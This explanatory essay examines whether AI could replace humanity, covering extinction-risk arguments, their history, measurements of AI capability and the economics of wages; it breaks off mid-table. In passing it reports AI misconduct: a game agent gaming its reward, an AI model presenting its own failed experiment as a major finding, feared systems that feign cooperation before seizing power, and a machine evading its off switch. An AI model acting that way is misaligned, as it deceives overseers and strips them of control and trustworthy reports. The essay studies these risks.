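# Could AI Replace Humanity, and Should Preventing Human Extinction Be a Priority for AI Policy?

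## The argument and its terms

Human replacement by artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems will take over the roles people now fill and, in the extreme case, exist in a world without people. Writers have speculated about it since the 1860s. It entered mainstream policy debate in 2023, when the heads of several leading AI companies and some of the field's most cited researchers signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

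In fiction the danger is usually a machine that turns on its makers. A quieter argument does without the hostile machine. It has five steps:

1. AI systems could come to do every task better and more cheaply than people.
2. Firms, governments and armies compete with one another, and competition would push them to move work, resources and decisions from people to AI.
3. People without economic or political weight might not survive.
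4. The disappearance of humanity would be a grave loss.
5. The risk is large enough, and open enough to influence, that preventing it should be a priority for policy.

Steps 1 to 3 are predictions about what AI could do, how organisations would respond and what would then happen to people. Step 4 is a value judgement. Step 5 depends on that judgement, on a probability of extinction high enough to worry about, and on some reason to think governments can change it. The argument can matter even if none of the predictions is likely. Suppose someone gives step 1 a 50% chance, and gives steps 2 and 3 the same chance if the steps before them hold. The chance of all three is then one in eight. Extinction would be unlikely, but that is still a very high risk of it.

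*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) separates "decisive" risk, an abrupt catastrophe caused by advanced AI, from "accumulative" risk, in which smaller, connected disruptions build up until they cross a critical threshold. The five steps describe an accumulative process. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert statements, found both kinds. Some experts fear a single system that cooperates at first and then seizes power, while others expect people to cede control piece by piece as AI takes over economic, political and social functions. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told the US Senate that people could lose control "by gradually handing it over".

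### AGI, superintelligence and alignment

Amadori and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can automate most of the tasks people perform, while other authors define it as AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence. Step 1 is stronger than either definition because it covers every task and adds a condition about cost. The cost condition matters because a machine that could do a nurse's job, but at ten times a nurse's wage, would not displace many nurses.

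Superintelligence is AI that thinks far better than the best humans in nearly every field. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, a computer system that thinks far better than people do "in virtually all domains of interest". The usual account is that AGI would lead to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems that can do AI research build better ones, which then do the next round of research faster.

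Alignment means making an AI system's aims and conduct fit what people intend or value. It is hard partly because developers train systems on a stand-in for what they want. In an example from Brookings, developers trained an agent to play a racing game by rewarding it for points, assuming this would lead it to win the race. Instead, the agent went round in circles collecting points and never finished.

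Amadori and colleagues use a narrower sense, in which an aligned system acts in accordance with its operators' goals. The difference matters for the five steps because a system can serve its operator perfectly while the operator uses it to replace ten thousand employees. If every operator does the same, people in general may lose their standing even though every system is aligned in this sense.

### Four outcomes

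Public debate often treats four quite different outcomes as one.

| Outcome | Do people survive? | Do people keep their influence? | Does intelligent life from Earth continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of jobs | Yes | Possibly, through votes, property and law | Yes |
| Disempowerment | Yes | No, permanently | Yes |
| Extinction with no successor | No | No | No |
| Extinction with AI successors | No | No | Yes, if AIs count |

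Each outcome can occur without the next. People who lose their jobs may still own shares, vote and draw public support, so showing that they would also lose their influence takes a further argument. Disempowered people may live for a very long time, even in comfort, if whoever or whatever holds power keeps them alive. Extinction with no successor could happen with quite modest AI, for instance if people used it to design a pathogen that killed everyone.

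Two abbreviations, x-risk and hx-risk, help with the last row of the table. *What are existential risks (x-risks)?* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential risk, or x-risk, as one that threatens "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". Extinction would destroy that potential, and a permanent global tyranny might too. Which threats qualify depends on who counts as humanity. According to AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary that attacks utilitarian influence in AI companies, researchers at Bostrom's now-closed Future of Humanity Institute sometimes used x-risk for threats to intelligent life originating on Earth, including AIs, and hx-risk for threats to human beings in particular.

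If everyone dies and nothing follows, hx-risk and x-risk count the outcome the same way. They differ when AIs succeed humanity and flourish, because humans are extinct but, on the broad reading, little or none of the long-term potential is lost. This difference can affect which policy looks best. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of human extinction from AI is 10%, and that flourishing AIs carry on in half of those cases. Leaving aside futures in which people survive badly, hx-risk is 10% and x-risk is 5%. A policy that halves the chance of extinction lowers hx-risk to 5% and x-risk to 2.5%. A policy that only guarantees that any AI successors flourish leaves hx-risk at 10% but lowers x-risk to zero. Someone minimising x-risk would therefore choose the second policy, even though it does nothing to prevent human extinction.

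In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves gives two good reasons not to equate existential catastrophe with the end of *Homo sapiens*. First, humanity will die out eventually, if only at the heat death of the universe, so only a premature end could be a catastrophe. Second, if humanity's descendants evolved into a distinct species, *Homo sapiens* would disappear without anything terrible having happened. The evolutionary case is gentler than the AI one, though, because nobody has to die early and each generation raises the next. Much of the dispute over step 4 is about whether AIs could have a similar relation to the people they followed.

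Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object to the broad usage on other grounds. They argue that the field's dominant approach defines existential risk as the loss of very large amounts of value, based on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that most people do not share. AI Frontiers goes further and accuses the institute of using the two terms to play down the harm of human extinction. The distinction between the terms is useful whatever the motive, because people who think human extinction is the worst possible outcome need a term for it that still applies if flourishing AIs replace humanity. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* advises writers to say "extinction" when they mean extinction, which is sensible in most cases.

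### From Butler to the 2023 statement

In *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), a half-satirical letter to The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, the English writer Samuel Butler asked what would succeed man as the dominant creature on earth, and answered that people were building it. Butler foresaw disempowerment, not extinction. Man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and would probably be better off, since the machines would depend on people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. This protection would last until machines could reproduce by themselves, which seemed to him very remote. His remedy was to destroy every machine immediately. He added that if people found this impossible, their servitude had already begun.

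The mathematician Alan Turing took up Butler's idea in 1951. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) reprints a passage in which he said that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that he expected them to take control at some stage. In a BBC talk the same year, he said that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but that even then the species would feel greatly humbled.

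I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of the cleverest person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, it could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The computing pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on television that nobody need build a machine with a man's intelligence, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could fairly probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the money.

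Good opens the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early, a sentence that later writers almost always leave out, as Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Yet the same paper raises the possibility that the human race will become redundant. In 1970, in remarks that Muehlhauser also reprints, Good explained that the off switch might fail because the machine could recommend its own operators and later replace them with robots. He then described extinction with AI successors, in which people become redundant and finally die out while a society of machines goes on without them. He thought that society would be pointless, with a value of zero, if the machines were not conscious.

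In *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1988) expected that soon "virtually no essential human function, physical or mental, will lack an artificial counterpart". He also expected machines to eventually maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, which would remove the protection Butler described. Culture could then pass from machine to machine, and the human race would lose its place to "its own artificial progeny", an outcome Moravec welcomed. Steps 1 to 3 had therefore all been published by 1988.

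Public attention came much later. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter that asked whether to develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and called for a pause in the largest AI experiments. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that became much better known: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, along with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists, but no leader of Meta had signed.

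The signatories committed themselves to a version of step 5 and to very little else. They gave no probability, date or account of how AI would cause extinction, and they proposed no law. They called for "a global priority alongside" others, which is weaker than the first priority, and did not say what governments should give up for it. They also did not explain why extinction would be bad, or whether flourishing AI successors would make it less so. The organisers intended this. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the preamble presents the statement as a way to open up discussion of severe risks that people find hard to raise. Holo's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter* reports that Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told The New York Times that a short text could unite experts who might disagree on specifics. The statement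 is therefore good evidence that many well-informed people take extinction from AI seriously, but no evidence that they accept steps 1 to 4, because a signatory might have had rogue superintelligence or engineered viruses in mind.

### Where people leave the argument

Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines. Believers in the "extinction doctrine" expect superintelligence soon and expect humanity to lose control of it. Believers in the "dominance doctrine" largely agree about the pace of progress but think the operators will stay in control, so the first country or company to build superintelligence will gain overwhelming power over the rest. They reject step 2 because they think AI's owners, not AI, will make the decisions, though everybody else could still be disempowered. In the "replacement doctrine", "replacement" means only that AI takes over some or most human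 tasks while civilisation goes on. Its adherents, who reject step 3, include people who expect nearly complete automation but still see humans taking part in the economy as owners of capital and as consumers.

The authors concede that the boundaries between the three doctrines are blurry and that many experts hedge. All three are also forecasts, so the scheme has no separate category for someone who expects AI to replace humanity and approves of it.

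In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the exact premises on which optimists and pessimists about AI risk disagree. They analysed 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman interview podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. A set of language models broke down what guests said about AI risk into conclusions and supporting premises, and labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value. Two human reviewers checked 200 of these chains of reasoning and accepted 196 without reservation. The models then paired optimists with pessimists and marked the root disagreements, those that do not depend on another disagreement. On existential risk, 7,526 of 9,182 pairs reached incompatible conclusions.

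The table shows each type's share of the root disagreements. The figure in brackets is the share one would expect from how often the speakers used premises of that type. Definitions make up the remainder.

| Type of premise | Existential risk | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) |
| Forecasts | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) |
| Current facts | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) |
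| Values | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) |

The guests mostly argue about what AI will do and why. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI capabilities will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure. Altman and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate many jobs, but Dalio doubts that the gains will spread or that the disruption will correct itself. The two also disagree about what is owed to people harmed by a transition that is good on average.

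One of the optimists' favourite arguments, made by ten guests, is that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. This is an objection to step 1, at least for now. Another, made by other guests, is that AI lacks the drives that would lead it to harm anyone, because people design it and it did not evolve. This answers the fear of a hostile machine but doesn't address step 2, which concerns the drives of firms and governments.

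The low figure for values calls for some caution, because podcast guests are not a representative sample of opinion and a guest who would be content to see humanity die out has reasons not to say so. Koçak and colleagues answer that their method recovers unstated premises, and 42.5% of the value premises they found were implicit. But the models infer only what a speaker's reasoning requires, so they cannot recover a value that the speaker has kept out of the conversation. Some people openly reject step 4. Successionism is the view that AIs should, or may rightly, take humanity's place, and AI Frontiers quotes the Turing Award winner Rich Sutton as saying that human extinction "would be OK" if people really were holding the universe back.

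A July 2025 Brookings commentary stops at step 5. It accepts that misaligned superintelligence could be extremely dangerous and that developers will eventually have to face the problem, but argues that policymakers should spend most of their time on more urgent harms. One of its reasons, that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician, is out of date. Its other reasons, that money and attention are scarce and that present harms also warrant them, do not depend on how capable the agents are.

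## Whether AI could come to do every task better than people

The case for step 1 starts from the human brain and does not depend on any particular AI system or on a forecast of progress.

### The argument in principle

The human brain is a physical object, weighing about 1.4 kilograms and running on roughly 20 watts, that can draft contracts, design bridges and calm frightened children. So a physical system can do each of these tasks, and nothing in known physics prevents people from building another one that can. Engineers would not have to copy the brain, just as aircraft designers did not have to copy birds.

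A few thinkers reject this. Dualists hold that the mind is not physical. The physicist Roger Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that mathematical insight cannot be computation and must depend on undiscovered physics. But his argument is about digital computers. Even if he is right, engineers who understood the missing physics could try to build machines that use it.

Step 1 requires machines that outperform people, so the argument needs a second premise, that nothing known makes the brain the best possible machine for these tasks. The brain's size is limited because a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and its energy use was limited by the food our ancestors could find. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and signals travel along nerve fibres at no more than about 120 metres a second. Electronic circuits switch billions of times a second, their signals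 travel at a large fraction of the speed of light, and a data centre can be as big as its owner can afford. Evolution also favoured whatever helped people survive and reproduce in small groups, so it is unlikely to have produced the best possible machine for tasks such as practising tax law.

This premise is weaker for skills such as grasping, balancing and recognising one another. Animals have been doing these things for hundreds of millions of years, so people may be much closer to what is physically possible. It is also hard to make a machine that runs more cheaply than the brain, which uses 20 watts.

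The third premise is about what people can do with a machine once they have one. It takes about 30 years to produce one good surgeon, but a developer who has trained one capable AI model can run as many copies as there are computers to run them on, and can give every copy an improvement made to one. AI agents are also typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

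Together, the premises support the claim that machines could do every task better than people. They don't establish when this might happen, and they support the cost condition less firmly.

People have moved to new tasks when machines took over old ones, and a common argument is that they will do so again. In 1900 about 40% of American workers were on farms, and now fewer than 2% are. People who left the land could find other work because tractors could plough but could not keep accounts or teach school. The AI in step 1 could do those jobs too. "Every task" also includes tasks nobody has thought of yet, so people would have to compete with AI on quality and price in any new kind of work. They would often be slower to take it up, too, because a person may need years to retrain, while a developer can assign thousands of copies of a model to a job as soon as one copy can do it.

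The reply would succeed if there were some lasting kind of work that AI could not do, or if AI took a long time to learn new work that people pick up quickly. Either might be true, but the history of farming is not evidence for it, because tractors were not general-purpose learners. (Someone who is worse than a machine at everything may still find paid work, but that depends on prices and wages.)

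### Objections about ability and objections about demand

If they are right, some objections to step 1 identify tasks that AI cannot do, and others identify tasks that people would rather not have AI do, however well it did them.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". Cyclists cannot state the rules by which they keep their balance, and an experienced nurse may see that a patient is getting worse before she can say why. This was a serious obstacle when programmers had to write down every rule a computer followed. Machine learning largely removes it, because a system can learn from examples what people cannot put into words. Physical skills are harder for machines to learn. In *Mind Children* Moravec pointed out that computers find adult reasoning comparatively easy and a toddler's perception and movement very hard.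 The internet holds trillions of words to train on but far fewer records of what fingers feel when they tie a knot, and robot hardware wears out. These limits are real, but they look like problems of data and engineering, and the human hand shows that they can be solved.

Ada Lovelace made the objection about originality in 1843, when she wrote that Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". Turing replied in 1950 that machines often surprised him. That reply was weak at the time, but a better one came in 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. Its 37th move in the second game was so unlike human play that expert commentators at first took it for a mistake, and AlphaGo went on to win the game. It is hard to define originality in a way that excludes this move.

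Judgement is a better candidate for a lasting human advantage. A computer can check a proof, but not whether a research question is worth five years of someone's life. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts, and they can't easily do that where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. But some people acquire good judgement despite the same shortage of feedback, so it can be learned, although perhaps not by the methods that worked for coding.

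The objection from consciousness is that a machine only manipulates symbols and neither understands nor feels anything. This would limit AI's ability only if some task could not be done without consciousness, and nobody has identified a task whose results require it. The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known version of the objection in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined a man in a room who speaks no Chinese but follows written rules for answering Chinese messages so well that people outside take him for a native speaker. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Even if he is right, the people outside still get good answers, and a patient whose tumour is found by an unconscious machine gets the same treatment as any other. Consciousness matters much more to step 4, where the question is what would be lost if AIs took our place.

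For some tasks, demand also depends on what kind of being does the work. Most people would not call something a friend if it listened well but felt nothing. Software that weighed evidence perfectly would still not satisfy a defendant's right to a jury of fellow citizens. Catholics believe that only an ordained priest can consecrate the bread and wine, so in their view a robot that spoke the words flawlessly would not have consecrated them. In a milder case, people still pay to watch human chess champions play each other, even though IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997.

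These cases do not refute step 1, because none of them involves a skill that AI lacks. They do mean that step 1 should claim only that AI could come to do better than people every task that can be described without mentioning who does it. This excludes fewer tasks than it first appears, because a priest also writes sermons, visits the sick and arranges roof repairs, and a parish may not mind who does the accounts. The number of excluded tasks can also fall, since legislators can change who may sit in judgement, and people who grow up talking to machines may come to feel differently about whether a friend must be human. How far demand for human workers in these roles could hold up wages is a question for economics.

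### What AI can do in late 2026

METR produces the best-known measure of progress. It times skilled professionals on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's time horizon is h. When t equals h, P is one half, so the horizon is the length of task at which the agent should succeed half the time. It measures how hard a task is, and an agent with a ten-hour horizon may finish a ten-hour task in one hour. A stricter standard shortens it considerably. If b is 1, the agent succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks a quarter as long.

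Horizons have grown faster than informed people expected. In January 2026 the longest on METR's measure was about five hours, and the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Within weeks a new model was estimated at 12 hours, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had too few long tasks to tell strong models apart. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is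 doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it would grow tenfold in a year.

The trend is more reliable than the individual time horizons. Most of the human times in the new set of tasks are estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler reworked METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI models to test whether multiplying the human time by the same factor always adds the same difficulty for AI. Difficulty rose much less between 3 and 30 minutes than between 30 minutes and 5 hours. Above half an hour the relation is close to the one METR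 assumes, so this finding changes the early part of the trend more than the recent part.

A larger problem is that METR's tasks are unlike most jobs. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. METR compares the human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer who knows nothing of the project, and warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's day of work. For its November update, METR therefore tried some tasks that call for judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI for its own researchers, who found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that METR rated the newest models, such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below" it a year earlier.

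OpenAI has studied the tasks its own staff give to AI agents. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. In September, OpenAI had announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. These results are compatible, since an agent may finish some tasks that take several days and still fail at about half of those that take a few hours.

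Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures from OpenAI and Google to estimate horizons on real work at 80% success. He estimated about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, and calculated that extrapolations from METR's measure would give horizons 33 and 41 times as long. The size of the gap is uncertain, because some of the tasks that staff hand over may be impossible, for example because the idea behind them is wrong. If a fifth of them were, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon. But METR's own warnings and OpenAI's findings also suggest that horizons are shorter on real work.

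In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI tried to automate its own staff's work. It gave six AI models 11 tasks from that work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results against the standard they apply to one another, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. The best two models averaged 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes one failure, in which GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented the missing answers as a major finding about the models. Epoch had already dropped the task of making basic charts from the test, because Anthropic's Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time and staff had begun to use it for that.

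Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research, the models recycled existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

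A model that meets 82% of requirements on average is further from automating whole tasks than it may seem. If a task has ten requirements and the model has an 82% chance of meeting each, independently of the others, it will meet all ten about 14% of the time. Automation could also come suddenly, because with a 98% chance per requirement the model would meet all ten about four times out of five.

The main test of AI on paid work outside AI companies and research groups is the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety developed it with Scale Labs. The projects are worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and count a project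 as automated if the AI's version is at least as good. In October 2025 the best agent automated 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026 GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3%, Opus 4.8 had reached 8.3% and Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, gives 16.1% for Fable 5. Judges still rated Fable 5's work worse than the professional's on about five projects in six, though Anthropic has since released two newer versions of Fable, so the July figure probably understates what agents can do now.

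All of these tests are done on a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls the newest models "almost" AGI, but he defines AGI as AI that equals most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. This definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people and, as he says, most actual jobs. High scores on such tests are therefore weak evidence of how well AI could do nursing, plumbing or cooking.

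### When researchers expect machines to do everything

Surveys of AI researchers have asked about two milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and "full automation of labor" arrives when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions are about ability rather than demand, because the surveys tell respondents to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service.

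*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports how 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals answered these questions in October 2023. The table gives their combined forecasts.

| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |

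Occupations are made up of tasks, so the dates for machines doing every occupation, in the second column, should be no later than the dates for every task, in the first. Instead, the even-odds date for occupations is 69 years later. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap, but they noted differences in how the survey presented the questions. Respondents who were asked about occupations had to consider particular jobs first, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have brought to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. If such differences can move an answer by decades, neither date deserves much confidence.

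The survey is also old. Respondents answered it when GPT-4 was the best public model, and their forecast date for AI outperforming people at every task had already moved 13 years closer in a single year. Newer surveys have mostly covered other questions. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which experts on average gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030. That scenario includes AI that outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks, but not AI that does every task better than people.

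Individual forecasts vary widely. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes that he now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it advanced so fast in mathematics. The researcher Ege Erdil expects this to take longer, and doubts that automating AI research would be enough to set off an intelligence explosion.

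These people are partly forecasting different things, since an AI could match every expert without being able to do physical work such as fixing a boiler. They also disagree about how much would follow once AI can do AI research, because AI systems working day and night might then solve the problems of judgement and robotics much faster than people would. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found it a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. A separate METR study, which Newsroom America describes as heavily redacted, suggested that AI might already be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* is more cautious about the company's own pace, because research has many bottlenecks and people there still set the priorities and judge which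 ideas to pursue.

### What "all tasks" would require

Average scores are a poor guide to when AI will be able to do every task, because that date depends on the last task it masters. A model that improves quickly at most tasks can still take years longer to master a few, and a single task that AI can't do is enough to keep a person in an otherwise automated job.

AI is not yet reliable enough to do every task better than people. A time horizon measured at 50% success helps track progress, but an airline needs a pilot who lands safely every time, and METR has too few tasks to measure success rates as high as 99%. AI would also have to acquire the knowledge that an employee builds up over years with the same colleagues and customers, most of which nobody writes down.

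Cost is another barrier. Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents. Someone paid $1 million a year costs about $4,000 per working day, so the agents are cheaper only if they do the work of about six such people. Cost is a weaker barrier than the others because the price of a given level of ability has tended to fall quickly, but it can delay automation wherever human labour is cheap.

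AI is most capable at computer work with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. It lags where people have to decide what is worth doing or judge quality without a rule, and it lags further where results take years to appear, as in choosing a research programme or bringing up a child. Physical work in places not set up for robots, such as rewiring an old house or safely lifting a frail patient out of bed, will probably be among the last work that AI can do better than people.

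## What happens to human work and wages

Even if engineers solve the remaining problems of judgement, reliability and robotics, so that AI can do every task better than people, people might still have paid work. Under Step 1, AI would also do everything more cheaply, but wages can fall, which would make people cheaper to employ. The economist David Ricardo showed in 1817 that a country can gain from trading with a neighbour even if it is worse than the neighbour at making everything. Many economists expect the same reasoning, known as comparative advantage, to apply to people and AI.

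### Comparative advantage and the wage ceiling

Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or 20 patient care plans in an hour, while a person can write one of either. The AI is faster at both, but it gives up five reports for each care plan it writes, whereas the person gives up only one. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in care plans. Each care plan she writes saves the AI three minutes, enough to write five reports, while each report she writes saves it only 36 seconds.

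So there is a gain from employing her, even though she is worse at everything. How much would she earn? A hospital that needs a care plan can rent the AI for three minutes. If an AI hour costs c, the plan costs c/20, and the hospital has no reason to pay a person more than that for an equally good plan. She makes one an hour, so her hourly wage cannot be higher than c/20. In general,

w ≤ c × max(h/a)

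where w is the hourly wage, and h and a are what a person and an AI produce per hour in a given task. The person should choose the task in which h/a is highest. Here that is care plans, at 1/20, compared with 1/100 for reports.

If an AI hour costs $10, the ceiling on the person's wage is $0.50 an hour. If it costs $1,000, the ceiling is $50. The person is equally skilled in both cases, and only the scarcity of AI time has changed. Trade always leaves something for people to do, but it does not guarantee a living wage. *On comparative advantage and AGI* cites the roughly one billion people in Africa who cannot afford a healthy diet today, although they too have a comparative advantage in something. The claim that trade always leaves people something to do also assumes that employing someone costs nothing beyond the wage. A hospital that needed ten minutes of AI time to check each human care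 plan would not accept the plans even for free.

Whether a wage of $0.50 leaves someone destitute depends on what it buys. If the AI makes both products, a report costs c/100, so a wage of c/20 buys five reports however much AI time costs. Working alone, the person could have written only one. When AI time gets cheaper, her wage falls, but so does the price of anything that takes only AI time to make. Food, housing and heating also take land, materials and energy, so their prices do not fall along with her wage, and they become harder for her to afford.

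How scarce AI time will be depends on the supply of computing. Zhu (2026), in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, derives the same kind of ceiling on wages from the price of renting chips. Zhu treats AI agents as a way of turning chips and electricity into work, so wages depend on how many chips and power stations there are, rather than falling to zero as they would if AI workers were in unlimited supply. At 2024–2025 prices, Zhu estimates a ceiling of $1 to $10 an hour for tasks that need the best models, and 5 to 20 cents where a small model is good enough. These figures are illustrative, since they rest on rough assumptions about how much computing an hour of skilled work takes. They also apply only where AI can fully replace a person, which it cannot yet do for lawyers, for example.

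The cost of a given level of AI performance on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to summaries on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page. If the $1,000 AI hour became cheaper at that rate, the wage ceiling would drop from $50 to less than $4 after one year and to about 30 cents after two.

Computing capacity is still limited. Epoch AI estimates that the chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents at once using the best models. The world has more than 3.5 billion workers, so there would be at most about one agent for every 20 workers, although agents work faster and can run around the clock. The same chips could run billions of agents with efficient open models. Demand could also keep AI time expensive. In an example from Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage*, a radiologist keeps the work that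 requires knowing the patient's circumstances, because the computing power needed for it could instead be used to read thousands of other scans.

### What the economic models predict

The wage ceiling depends on the price of AI time, which is taken as given. Economists have built models of what would happen to wages as machines took over more and more tasks.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all work into small tasks that differ in how much computing a machine needs to do them. People can do every task, while machines can do only those that need less than a certain amount of computing, a limit that rises over time. The tasks complement one another, so doing much more of one is of little use without more of the rest. In any task that machines can do, a unit of capital (machines, computers and buildings) does as much as a unit of labour.

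In this model, automation makes the economy more productive, which raises the value of the work that only people can do, but it also crowds people into fewer tasks. At first the productivity effect is larger, so wages rise. Eventually so few human tasks remain that some people have to do work that machines can also do, and from then on a worker earns only what a machine would. With K units of capital and L of labour, this happens when machines can do a share K/(K + L) of all tasks. In one example with ten times as much capital as labour, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, start to fall at about 83%, and have lost about 85% of their value by the time the share reaches the threshold of 91%.

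That example holds the amount of capital fixed. In reality people would save and invest, and more capital makes labour scarce again. Wages therefore depend on how fast automation advances relative to investment. Korinek and Suh simulate this in four scenarios.

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year | Rise indefinitely |
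| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
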